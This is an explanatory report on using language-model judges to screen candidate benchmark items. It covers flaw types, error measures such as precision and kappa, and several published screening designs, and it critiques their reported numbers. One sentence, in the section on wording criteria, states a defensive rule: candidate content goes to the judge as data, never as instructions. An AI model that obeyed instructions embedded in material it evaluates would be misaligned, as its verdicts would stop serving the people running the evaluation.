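# Using a language model to pre-screen candidate benchmark items

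## What it means to pre-screen benchmark candidates with a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI systems to measure and compare them. An *item* is one task together with whatever a scorer needs to mark the response. In a multiple-choice exam, an item consists of a question, its options and the letter of the correct one. In a programming benchmark, it may consist of a written request, a folder of files and a test program. Developers usually publish the result as the share of items a system got right. A bad item introduces an error into this score, which people use to decide where to put money and engineering effort.

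A *candidate* is an item that someone has proposed for a benchmark but that has not yet been admitted. Candidates come from old exams, web forums, paid writers and volunteers, and increasingly from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some are unusable, and finding them takes up reviewers' limited time. In pre-screening, a language model reads each candidate first. This model, called the *judge*, returns a *verdict* of pass or fail on each of several *criteria*, which are separately checkable requirements, such as that the question has a single correct answer. A fail verdict is called a *flag*. A rule that the developers set beforehand then determines whether the candidate is dropped, admitted or sent to a human reviewer.

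### One candidate from collection to admission

Suppose a team is building a benchmark of everyday arithmetic, and a contributor submits this question: "A cyclist sets out at 9:00 to ride 60 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, and she rests for 15 minutes every hour; when does she arrive?" The contributor gives 12:30 as the reference answer, or key, that a scorer will compare responses to.

The question goes into a pool of a few thousand others. A text-matching program finds a duplicate that differs only in punctuation and keeps one copy. This step needs no judgement and takes almost no computation.

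The judge then receives a prompt containing the definition of one criterion, the question and the answer key, and must return a verdict with a short reason. The question passes four criteria because it is harmless, names no real person, concerns arithmetic and needs nothing beyond its own text. The judge fails it on a fifth criterion, that the wording must allow only one answer, because the cyclist arrives at 12:30 if she rests after each hour of riding but at 12:45 if she rests for the last quarter of each hour on the clock.

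A flag on a *hard* criterion rejects the candidate without human review, while a flag on a *soft* criterion sends it to a reviewer. This team made ambiguity a soft criterion, so a reviewer reads the question, agrees that it is ambiguous, changes the wording to "after each full hour of riding", checks that 12:30 now follows, and admits the item. Under a hard criterion, the benchmark would have lost a question that takes seconds to fix. If the judge had missed the ambiguity, the question could have entered the benchmark without human review, and every system that answered 12:45 would have lost a point for a sensible reading. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same sequence of duplicate removal, judge and expert review to requests for web pages.

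### What can be wrong with a candidate

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from subject experts. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which re-examines the benchmark, counts a problem as valid if it is self-consistent and specified fully enough to determine the solution, and an answer as valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units and format. Most flaws violate one of these two conditions.

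An ambiguous item has several defensible answers, but its answer key accepts only one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question from the same exam about metal fatigue, where the solver must assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a system that chooses it loses the point however well it reasons.

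A task with contradictory requirements has no correct response, as when it asks for a summary of at most 50 words that quotes a 60-word paragraph in full. In a milder form of this flaw, the clues in a question point to different answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports medical questions of this kind in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In one, the patient's history suggested diarrhoea caused by antibiotics, but the laboratory culture was positive for Salmonella.

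Other MMLU questions refer to a missing photograph or chart, which no amount of skill can replace. An item can also develop this flaw after release, when something it depends on becomes unavailable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which covers the maintenance of a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, uses the term "task drift" for tasks that change after release because a software package, public web service or web page they rely on has changed. Screening before release can identify these dependencies, but it can't predict when they will break.

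Private data in an item is a problem even when a system can answer the item well. For example, a customer-service task pasted from a real inbox, with the sender's name and phone number still in it, harms the sender as soon as the benchmark is public.

Wrong answer keys often come from simple mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced one to the program that computes reference answers for a set of tax questions. The program left out a rule that keeps an amount from falling below zero, so it rejected answers that applied the rule. In a Thai exam, Truong and colleagues found a question where software reading the scanned page had probably mistaken the correct option, seven, for a three, because the two Thai numerals look alike. A reader, whether human or model, generally has to solve an item to notice that its key is wrong.

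Last, a sound item may still be off-topic. AIR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and some of its prompts are rewritten in heavy slang. Truong and colleagues found that the rewriting sometimes removed the harmful content, leaving only the slang.

Whether something counts as a flaw can depend on the benchmark. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point out that two correct options are a flaw in a question that allows one choice, but not in one that allows several. Similarly, a question about a diagram in a lecture video works only when presented with the video. The judge therefore needs information about the benchmark's purpose as well as the item itself.

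### Why nobody reads everything

Having people read candidate items is slow, and the results can still be poor. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) paid three contractors for 60 hours each to check 1,200 short scenarios written by a language model, or about three minutes per scenario per person. The researchers answered the same questions themselves for a sample of the scenarios and estimated the contractors' error rate at 28 to 85 percent, depending on the type of strategic game the scenario was meant to describe.

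Reviewing MMLU's 14,000 questions at three minutes each would take one person 700 hours, and no one person is qualified to review them all, because they span 57 subjects from chemistry to philosophy. Harder questions take longer to check. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited reviewers with graduate degrees but did not expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing, they estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4 percent of the public questions.

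People also cite fatigue, which is a plausible reason but has little measurement behind it. Yang and colleagues assert that manual labelling across 54 similar categories "drifts with panel fatigue", but report no test of this.

If nobody reads the candidate items, bad ones can distort a benchmark's rankings. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23 percent reported no quality control. Once the best systems answer nearly every sound question correctly, even a few percent of bad items decide the order among them. About 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. According to Truong and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before those questions were corrected and second from the top afterwards. Balepur and colleagues also found that removing badly written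 items shifts rankings more than removing items at random. Moore and Diana caution that the remaining items may also differ in subject and difficulty, so the shift alone does not prove that bad writing caused it.

### Admissibility, difficulty and grading

In this report, pre-screening means using a language model to judge whether a candidate benchmark item is admissible, meaning free of disqualifying flaws. Benchmark builders also use language models in two other ways that are easy to confuse with pre-screening. A model can help establish how hard an item is, normally by attempting it, and it can grade other systems' answers once the benchmark exists.

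*Humanity's Last Exam* separated screening, review and grading. Several models attempted each proposed question, and more than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Human experts then decided which of those were fit to use. Another model, o3-mini, graded answers to the finished exam by comparing them with the answer key.

Models fail broken items as well as hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't show that an item is admissible. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, tested 2,200 candidates on four models, and all four missed 147 of the candidates that went on to manual review. Those might have been difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and only a person could tell which. *SciDocBench* (2026), a benchmark about scientific documents, discards any question that four models all answer correctly, but it likewise requires independent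 confirmation of any that all four fail.

A difficulty filter can raise the share of flawed items. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have a wrong answer key, and a model solves 80 percent of the other 90. A filter that keeps only the items where the model's answer disagrees with the key will keep 18 sound items. It will also keep all 10 flawed items if the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share of flawed items then rises from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

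Some screens check both admissibility and difficulty. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange sites. Simple rules cut these to 33,916, and model judges cut those to 7,685, from which people chose 500. The judges assessed admissibility by whether a question was well-defined, solvable in principle and objective. They also assessed difficulty by how likely a model's attempt was to be right and how likely an expert was to solve the question. The total of 26,231 questions they rejected therefore doesn't separate flawed questions from those that were merely too easy.

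A benchmark item can also be invalid because its answers are graded incorrectly. Truong and colleagues had people inspect the first 100 questions of GSM8K. About 30 counted as invalid, 93 percent of them because of grading faults. One scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for the same question. A judge model given only the question and its answer key can't detect this kind of fault.

The jobs also have different histories. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write pairs of sentences for a test of logical inference, kept the half on which another model's predictions had varied most during its training, and left the rest of the work to crowdworkers. That filter looked for instructive items, so it was closer to a difficulty check than to a search for flaws. In March 2023 Chan and colleagues tried using a language model to check 30 scenarios against several requirements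 at once. With one group of questions, the model caught all six bad scenarios but wrongly rejected eight good ones; with another, it missed all four bad ones. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of "LLM-as-a-judge" to other papers from 2023, which used it to judge models' answers. By 2025 *UQ* was using judges to filter tens of thousands of candidate questions, and in 2026 the practice is routine. *MoveBench* (2026), on sports and health coaching, automatically rejects every question that its model rates as a moderate or high risk and sends the rest to experts. *ChemExplain* (2026) put its whole corpus of chemistry questions through a model and had experts rate 600 of them. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) automates the initial quality control and leaves the final review to experts.

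### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of error on a single criterion. It can flag an item that meets the criterion (a *false flag*) or pass an item that fails it (a *missed flaw*). The *base rate* is the share of candidates that fail the criterion. The table shows invented results for a judge screening 100 candidates with a base rate of 10 percent.

| | Item has the flaw (10) | Item lacks the flaw (90) |
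|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it (18) | 8 correct flags | 10 false flags |
| Judge passes it (82) | 2 missed flaws | 80 correct passes |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are flawed, here 8 of 18, or 44 percent. *Recall* is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. A judge with low precision throws away good items or wastes reviewers' time on them, and one with low recall lets flawed items into the benchmark.

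The judge's *accuracy*, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 88 percent. A program that passes every item would catch none of the 10 flawed items but would still have a higher accuracy, 90 percent, because the other 90 items have no flaw.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of real screening tools. SAQUET, a checker for exam questions, was 94.13 percent accurate over 5,149 decisions, but Moore and Diana calculated that never flagging anything would have been 93.09 percent accurate on the same decisions. When Balepur and colleagues tested models on exam questions written for students, the small model Gemma-3 27B was 93 percent accurate and GPT-5 was 87 percent accurate, yet Gemma's verdicts were barely better than chance.

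Cohen's kappa shows the difference by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the chance agreement, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The judge in the table flags 18 percent of items, and 10 percent are flawed. If its flags were unrelated to the flaws, 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018 of all items would be both flawed and flagged, and 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.738 would be both sound and passed. That makes *c* 0.756 and kappa (0.88 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or about 0.51. The program that passes everything has a kappa of 0. In the tests on exam questions, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.30 and Gemma 0.02.

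However, kappa and precision both change with the base rate of flawed items, even when the judge stays the same. If the judge in the table screened a batch with 50 flawed items in 100, and still caught 80 percent of the flawed items and wrongly flagged one sound item in nine, its precision would double to 88 percent and its kappa would rise to 0.69. Kappa or precision measured on one pool of candidates is therefore a poor guide to another pool unless one knows how many flaws each pool held.

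Sorting items into the table's columns also requires knowing which items have the flaw. In practice, this knowledge comes from human labels, and people disagree. Two crowdworkers labelling the same unrevised sentence pairs for Liu and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.60. Some of a judge's apparent errors will therefore be errors in the labels.

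## How published benchmarks have set up the screening stage

Published screening stages differ most in what happens after the model flags a candidate. Some teams discard the candidate, some ask a person about it, and some rewrite it and run the judge again. Cookie-Bench, Baidu's benchmark of web-page requests, discards candidates with certain flaws and asks a person about those with others. The paper describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to check whether its steps are consistent.

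### Cookie-Bench, step by step

The finished benchmark contains 1,000 requests. Yang and colleagues took 514 of them from users of an in-house product and from public evaluation channels. Crowdworkers wrote the other 486, partly to fill categories that real users rarely ask about. A program removed duplicates and near-duplicates, and a judge then assessed each remaining request on seven criteria.

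| Criterion | A request fails if it... | Effect of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | asks for harmful or illegal content, or content that targets someone | Reject |
| Privacy | contains personal details, passwords or the names of non-public entities | Reject |
| Task direction | asks for something other than front-end work, the part of a website that runs in the browser | Route |
| Clear intent | is ambiguous, contradictory or too vague to implement | Route |
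| Executability | can't run in an ordinary browser without proprietary services, live outside data or private datasets | Reject |
| Few external dependencies | needs a particular web address, paid material or a user's own login | Route |
| Logical completeness | sets requirements that can't all hold, or refers to something missing | Reject |

Four of the criteria are therefore hard and three are soft. The rule accepts only requests that pass all seven.

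Yang and colleagues don't explain why they made these four criteria hard. A hard criterion makes sense for safety, because a harmful request doesn't belong in the benchmark however well written it is. The reason is less obvious for privacy. That criterion covers details that need redacting, and reviewers at the next stage redact the names of authors and products, so the rule discards some requests that an editor could have repaired.

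The judge ran at a low temperature, which reduces randomness in its choice of words, so that repeated runs would usually give the same verdicts. A second model rejudged a fraction of the accepted requests to check for errors peculiar to the first.

Every request the judge accepts goes to reviewers with front-end experience. They check its difficulty and category, confirm that someone could build the page for an ordinary browser, and decide whether to admit it. Only requests the judge rejects can therefore skip human review. To catch mistaken rejections, the reviewers also re-examine a sample of the judge's rejections and acceptances, and they can overrule any of them.

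This arrangement protects the benchmark well against missed flaws because a person gets a second chance to notice each one. It saves less work than a reader might expect, given the judge's stated purpose of leaving experts only the cases that need human judgement.

### Where the description does not add up

Yang and colleagues put all seven criteria in one prompt and ask for all seven verdicts in one structured response. They say the judge assesses the criteria independently, so that one failure can't mask another. But a language model writes each verdict with its earlier ones in view, so nothing in this setup keeps the verdicts independent, whereas seven separate calls would. How much judging the criteria together distorts the verdicts in practice would have to be measured.

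The main causes of automatic rejection that Yang and colleagues report don't match the rule either. For users' requests, these are dependence on particular websites or private servers, and vague intent. For crowdworkers' requests, they are drift from the intended task and, less often, logical incompleteness. Only logical incompleteness is a hard criterion, so a request with just one of the other three flaws should have gone to an expert.

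Overlap between the criteria may explain part of this. A page that needs a private server fails on executability as well as on external dependencies, so the hard criterion would reject it. Similarly, a contradictory request fails on both clear intent and logical completeness. But overlap doesn't easily explain the rejection of one-phrase requests, which are vague without being contradictory.

The task drift is even odder. Yang and colleagues say these requests collapsed into template pages for creating, reading, updating and deleting records. But such pages are front-end work, and the benchmark's own categories include order-management systems of this kind. The judge may have applied a standard that isn't in the written criterion, or Yang and colleagues may have counted some of the experts' rejections as automatic ones.

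The executability criterion also conflicts with one of the benchmark's categories. It excludes pages that rely on live outside data, but this category consists of tools that query live data, such as a real-time exchange-rate converter. A judge that applied the criterion literally would reject every request in the category, and only the audit sample could reveal the mistake. The conflict disappears if a page may use made-up exchange rates. Cookie-Bench's grading instructions do excuse missing outside services, but the judge that screens the requests would need the same instruction.

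Yang and colleagues don't report how many requests the judge accepted, rejected and routed, which would help to settle these questions. Those counts can't be worked out from the totals either. The pool began with 1,000 requests, and a program removed 36 as duplicates, leaving 964. The judge and the experts then rejected some of those, yet the finished benchmark has 1,000. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to adjustments during expert review, including duplicates that they kept on purpose. But putting back all 36 would restore the total to 1,000 only if nobody had rejected anything. Other requests must have been added later, and it is unclear where they came from or whether the judge screened them.

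Screening and review may have removed about 17 percent of the requests, though this is a guess based on the reported language counts. Yang and colleagues translated part of the pool to balance its languages, which gave 239 requests in Chinese, 239 in English and 53 in each of six other languages. These add up to 796, not 1,000. They also report keeping 55.2 percent of the Chinese requests in Chinese, which implies that the pool held 433 Chinese requests at this point. Elsewhere they count 637, which is 204 more, the same as the gap between 796 and 1,000. They may therefore have balanced the languages in a pool of 796 and added 204 Chinese requests afterwards. If 796 was the number that survived screening and review, those stages removed 168 of 964 requests.

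Some vague requests still reached the finished benchmark. Yang and colleagues use the two-word request "Super Mario" as their worked example, although they list single-phrase prompts among the main causes of rejection. An expert may have let it through deliberately, since most developers would know what to build. Vagueness also seems to have affected scores. Models did worse on easy requests than on medium ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to requests such as "build a personal homepage". These leave so much open that models add unrequested features and lose marks for them.

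Yang and colleagues don't name the judge. They say its temperature matched that of another step, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted requests into categories at a temperature of 0.2. They compared that sorting with human labels on 540 requests and found 90.5 percent agreement. They report no such test for the seven screening criteria, and no results from the second model or the experts' audit, so the judge's rates of false flags and missed flaws are unknown.

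### Five other designs

Other teams have made different choices about how many judges to use, what counts as a flag and how to handle flagged items. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can check claims against large databases. GPT-5 wrote the claims, and three judges from different companies screened them. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents KINA, a set of 899 multiple-choice questions from 261 academic fields. In KINA, the judges come after human experts.

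DBench-Bio, a biology benchmark from Yang, Lin and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), turns newly published research abstracts into questions every month and is designed to run without human review of individual items. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) used a judge to clean up two existing test sets in *DKL*, a study of how to teach models the contents of new documents. In *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols*, Amiruddin puts model-written prompts and responses through nine checks and repairs those that fail.

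| Design | Judges | Response to a flag | Role of people | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues | One, plus a second model for some accepted items | Reject on four criteria, route on three | Review every survivor and audit a sample of verdicts | None for the screening judge |
| ClaimDB, Theologitis and colleagues | Three | Discard if any judge flags any criterion | Label 300 claims to adjust and test the prompt | Caught 4 of 4 flawed claims; removed about 14% of all claims |
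| KINA, Jin and colleagues | Three | Revise or discard unless two judges vote yes | Review items before the judges do, and recheck repairs | About a third of items needed repair |
| DBench-Bio, Yang, Lin and colleagues | One | Discard below 4 of 5 for relevance, or below 5 of 5 for clarity or centrality | Score 200 items to test the judge | Judge passed a test of agreement with experts |
| DKL test sets, Bhushan and colleagues | One | Discard anything below 10 of 10 | Label 100 items to test the judge | Caught about 71% of ill-formed items; removed 26% and 32% of the two sets |
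| Nine-check filter, Amiruddin | One judge role, nine checks | Repair and judge again | Provide ratings for comparison | Closer agreement with human raters |

### Discarding a claim on any flag

Each ClaimDB item pairs a claim with a label for whether the database supports the claim, contradicts it or lacks the information to decide. The judges see both, along with the question and answer GPT-5 used to write the claim. They check whether the label is correct and whether the claim makes sense on its own. If the label is "not enough information", they also check whether the claim belongs to its assigned subcategory and whether it reveals how the database is organised.

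Theologitis and colleagues prompted the judges to answer "no" when unsure, and discarded a claim if any judge answered "no". They chose this rule to catch as many as possible of the claims a person would reject, and accepted that it would also discard good ones. They kept OpenAI's models off the panel because OpenAI's GPT-5 had written the claims.

Theologitis and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand, adjusted the panel's prompt on half of them and tested it on the other half. The panel discarded all 4 problematic claims in the test half, but they don't report how many of the 146 sound claims it also discarded. The panel removed about 14 percent of the full set.

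These figures allow a rough estimate of how many sound claims were lost. Four flawed claims in 150 is a flaw rate of 2.7 percent. The panel removed 14 percent of the claims, so if it caught every flawed one, the other 11.3 percentage points, or about four in five discarded claims, would have been sound. The finished benchmark has 53,368 claims, so the pool held about 62,000 before screening. On the same assumption, the panel would have discarded about 7,000 sound claims to remove about 1,650 flawed ones.

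With only four cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the flaw rate is wide, from 0.7 to 6.7 percent. The share of discarded claims that are sound would be 95 percent at the low end of that interval and just over half at the high end. The interval for the share of flawed claims that the panel catches is wider, from 40 to 100 percent. The estimate above assumes that the panel catches all of them, which is the assumption most favourable to the panel. Any flawed claims it missed would raise the share of sound claims among those it discarded.

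The verdicts on labels support the same conclusion. Theologitis and colleagues found no wrong label of this kind among the 150 test claims. If those claims are typical, the true rate of wrong labels is unlikely to exceed 2.4 percent. The panel flagged 5.6 percent of all claims for a wrong label, so more than half of these flags were probably false.

False flags add up quickly under such a rule. If each of three judges wrongly flagged 4 percent of sound claims, and their mistakes were unrelated, 11.5 percent of sound claims would receive at least one false flag.

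ClaimDB could discard some sound claims and still fill its two test sets, because a model wrote the claims and each set needed only about 1,000. The greater risk is that the discarded claims differ from the rest. A judge told to answer "no" when unsure may well be unsure most often about complicated claims, and discarding those would make the benchmark easier. Comparing a sample of discarded sound claims with the claims that remained would show whether this happened.

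### Scores with a cut-off

A judge can also score each item, and the team then keeps only items at or above a threshold. Bhushan and colleagues did this with questions and answers about two IBM technical manuals. Their judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, gave up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for usefulness. They kept only items with all 10 points, so an item that lost a point on any criterion was dropped.

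The filter cut one test set from 425 items to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. In a sample of 100 items, 50 from each set, human experts found 24 that were vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The judge had removed about 71 percent of these, or 17 items. Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many sound items in the sample it removed. If it removed items from the sample at the same rate as from the full sets, it would have removed about 29, including 12 of the 76 sound items, or roughly 16 percent. The share of ill-formed items would then have fallen from 24 percent to about 10 percent.

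By these estimates, the judge wrongly removed a larger share of sound items than ClaimDB's panel did, but more than half of its removals were justified, compared with about one in five of the panel's. That share was higher because of the base rate of flawed items, since nearly a quarter of the manual questions were ill-formed.

The prompt had problems that a stricter threshold can't fix. The judge had to assess factual accuracy without the manual, so it could only compare an answer with what it had learned in training. Bhushan and colleagues had adapted the prompt from a kit for making synthetic data, and it defined usefulness as "value for model learning", which has little to do with whether a question is a fair test. The prompt also illustrated the required format with sample ratings of 8 and 9. If these pulled the judge's scores towards them, sound items would have fallen below the cut-off.

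DBench-Bio's judge scores each item from 1 to 5 for relevance to biology, clarity, and centrality (whether the question concerns the study's main finding). An item needs at least 4 for relevance and 5 for the other two. The same model family, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes and judges the questions, so self-preference may inflate the scores.

Yang, Lin and colleagues had three biology experts score 200 items. They then tested statistically whether a model judge could stand in for a human annotator, by comparing how well the model and that annotator agreed with the remaining annotators. The judge passed on all three criteria. The experts also agreed almost perfectly with one another, scoring 0.93 to 0.99 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. But agreement this high would be expected if nearly every item deserved top marks, so the sample may have held very few bad items. The agreement scores don't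 show how many of those the judge would catch.

One of the published questions has a flaw that none of the three criteria covers. It asks for the key mechanisms within cancer cells that help them evade the immune system, and the answer key lists four. A model named some of these and other plausible mechanisms, and Yang, Lin and colleagues classed its response as an omission. The question is clearly worded and may well reflect the abstract's main point, but a well-informed reader can't tell which four mechanisms the key contains. A criterion on whether the question determines its answer could have caught this.

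### Repairing flagged items

Discarding rejected items makes sense when a model can write thousands more. KINA's 899 questions cost about $100,000, or $111 each, so its makers had good reason to save a question where they could. A program checks each question's format and difficulty, and two experts who don't know each other's identity review its factual accuracy, logic and sources, and the plausibility of its wrong options. Three judges then vote. If fewer than two approve the question, it goes back to its writer for revision or leaves the pool.

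Unlike Cookie-Bench's judges, KINA's rate how much knowledge a question covers, how specific it is to its discipline, its social and economic impact, and its practical value. These ratings mostly concern whether a question is worth asking, so a question can score well on all four even if its answer key is wrong. Jin and colleagues also describe the vote as a filter for remaining ambiguity, but none of the four ratings measures ambiguity. A manual check after the vote still found questions whose text no longer matched their options.

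Those questions and the ones the judges had returned were then repaired. One program, running on GPT-5.2 Pro, searched the web for evidence against each question's explanation, and another revised the wording or added missing premises. A human reviewer scored each revised question again before it could return to the pool.

About a third of the questions needed at least one such repair. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier audit, in which Jin and colleagues found fault with only 3.4 percent of the items that both experts had approved. (The figure was 8.7 percent in an early phase, when reviewers received a flat fee instead of competing for a bonus.) Perhaps the audit missed most of the defects, the later checks applied a stricter standard, or many of the repaired questions were already acceptable. Separate counts of the questions that the judges returned and those found by hand would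 help show what the vote contributed.

Amiruddin normally repairs items that fail a check. A judge applies nine checks to each item, including format, consistency of numbers and evidence, factual accuracy, suitability for the audience, and novelty. When an item fails one, the judge writes specific instructions for fixing it. The item is then revised or regenerated and judged again, and it enters the benchmark only after passing all nine.

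If every failed check meant rejection, a long list of checks would discard many sound items. If each of nine checks wrongly failed 5 percent of sound items, and the errors were independent, 37 percent of sound items would fail at least one. Repairing failed items instead of rejecting them keeps those sound items, though some will be edited unnecessarily.

Repeated attempts also give a flawed item more chances to pass. If a judge misses a certain flaw 20 percent of the time and the revisions don't fix it, the item has a 49 percent chance of passing within three independent attempts. The revisions may also make the item fit the judge's preferences without making it a better test.

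Amiruddin reports that the repaired datasets agree better with human raters and separate models more consistently than datasets filtered once or not at all. The design also includes a published record for each item, with its score on every check, its repair history and the version of the judge. Outsiders could use these records to count how many attempts each item needed and look for flaws in items that passed only after several.

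## Wording the criteria and judging each one separately

Cookie-Bench's criterion of clear intent covers ambiguity, contradiction and vagueness, so a reviewer who sees an item flagged on it doesn't know which flaw to look for. A criterion's wording limits how precise a verdict can be, so the wording needs attention before anyone chooses a judge or a rejection rule.

### From a vague criterion to a usable one

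Suppose the team building the arithmetic benchmark starts with the criterion "The task is clear". One judge could apply this to grammar and another to missing information. The question about the cyclist's rests is grammatical and seems complete, but it has two defensible answers, so either verdict would be reasonable. If the team mainly wants to catch questions like that one, it could write this instead:

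| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The wording of the question allows exactly one final answer. |
| Definition | Fail the question if a careful reader could interpret it in two ways that lead to different final answers. Ignore grammar, difficulty and whether the answer key is right. |
| Reference | Use only the question and the attached list of conventions, such as "speeds are constant unless the question says otherwise". |
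| Passing example | "Train leave at 14:10 and trip take 95 minute. When it arrive?" The grammar is poor, but the only answer is 15:45. |
| Failing example | "Ana has 12 stickers, three times more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" Some readers will answer 4 and others 3. |
| Response | Give two interpretations and the answer that follows from each, or write that you found only one. Then write "pass" or "fail". |

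Missing information and contradictory requirements then become separate criteria with their own definitions.

A criterion should contain one requirement because a stray clause can change what the judge measures. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries on four qualities. They compared the scores with experts' ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three of the qualities, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

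The fluency instructions also said that summaries should have no formatting problems, and every summary in the collection was in lower case. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the formatting clause contributed to the result. It may not be the whole explanation, because crowdworkers also disagreed with the experts about fluency. But the models' internal activity evidently contained relevant information, since a simple classifier trained on it predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen.

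The fixed reference matters because some criteria can't be checked without one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) audited 300 criteria from existing benchmarks. Most could be checked directly, and the main fault among the rest was the lack of a fixed reference. One criterion, for example, required the "most up-to-date" information without naming a source or a date. The team then built RuVerBench, which pairs 2,458 criteria with model-written research reports and records of models' coding sessions, and had people judge whether each report or record met its criterion.

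They removed about 6 percent of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They also excluded criteria that depended on taste, combined several independent conditions or duplicated others. Since these criteria came from published benchmarks that people had already checked, a team's first draft will probably contain a larger share of bad ones. Even after filtering, two independent groups of annotators disagreed on nearly 10 percent of the verdicts (kappa = 0.81).

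Screening criteria can have the same fault. "Needs only common software" means little without a list of permitted packages, and "matches the benchmark's topic" requires a written description of that topic.

Definitions and examples can guard against two mistakes that Peng and colleagues found among the judges' errors. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence. In one case, a criterion required a table row to include three particular details, and the judge passed a row that had other details instead. Judges also added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right safeguard because the answer didn't explicitly call it necessary. Including a near miss among the failing examples addresses the first mistake, and listing things to ignore addresses the second. These precautions are sensible, but Peng and colleagues didn't test whether they work.

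A pass-or-fail verdict suits screening because the rule must eventually determine what happens to the candidate. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no criteria because people can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own definitions and more subjective calibration. But a binary verdict can't distinguish a slight flaw from a severe one. A team that needs this distinction can write two criteria, such as one for any ambiguity and one for ambiguity that a small edit couldn't fix.

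The short reason lets a reviewer who sees both interpretations of a question confirm or dismiss the flag in seconds, instead of having to find the ambiguity again from a bare "fail". The reason should come before the verdict, because a language model writes its response in order and the reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first. The order matters less for models that reason at length before responding.

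The prompt must also present everything inside a candidate as data to judge, never as instructions for the judge to follow.

### What extra detail improves

A longer definition makes verdicts steadier, but it may not make them more informative. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it distinguishes a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues treated each judged text as the student and slightly altered versions of the judge's prompt as the questions. They altered the prompt without changing what it asked for, by adding typing errors to five words, inserting three extra line breaks, or replacing five verbs and adjectives with synonyms.

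They calculated two measures from the resulting scores. Each rating groups texts of similar estimated quality more or less tightly, and the first measure, which they call prompt consistency, is the relative variation in that tightness between prompt versions. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.1. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values of at least 0.7.

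They then tried short and detailed definitions with seven judges that rated replies in a conversation. Under the short version of one criterion, the judge only had to decide whether the reply was understandable. The detailed version added that a reader should grasp the meaning without guessing or rereading, and it listed faults such as broken sentences and unclear references.

More detailed wording generally made the scores less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. For naturalness, for example, the variation fell from 0.29 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.28 to 0.10 for GPT-4o, but rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout. Asking judges to reason before scoring helped some further and made others worse.

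Marginal reliability barely improved overall. For understandability it ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 with the short definition and from 0.36 to 0.67 with the detailed one, so no judge reached 0.7. One possible reason is that nearly all the replies were understandable, which would leave little variation to measure. Another is that the detailed definition was no narrower than the short one, since it covered grammar, sentence structure, references and logic.

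A finer scale improved reliability more. When Choi and colleagues replaced three-point scales with five-point ones, reliability rose to at least 0.90 on naturalness, coherence and engagingness for all seven judges. Seven-point scales brought no consistent further gain. A screen need not use five-point scores, though, because the team would have to choose a cut-off, and the extra precision helps only if it lies near that cut-off.

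The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to wording. The published prompts give the naturalness scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another. They also require all five scores in one response, so a longer definition of one criterion could have affected the scores on the others.

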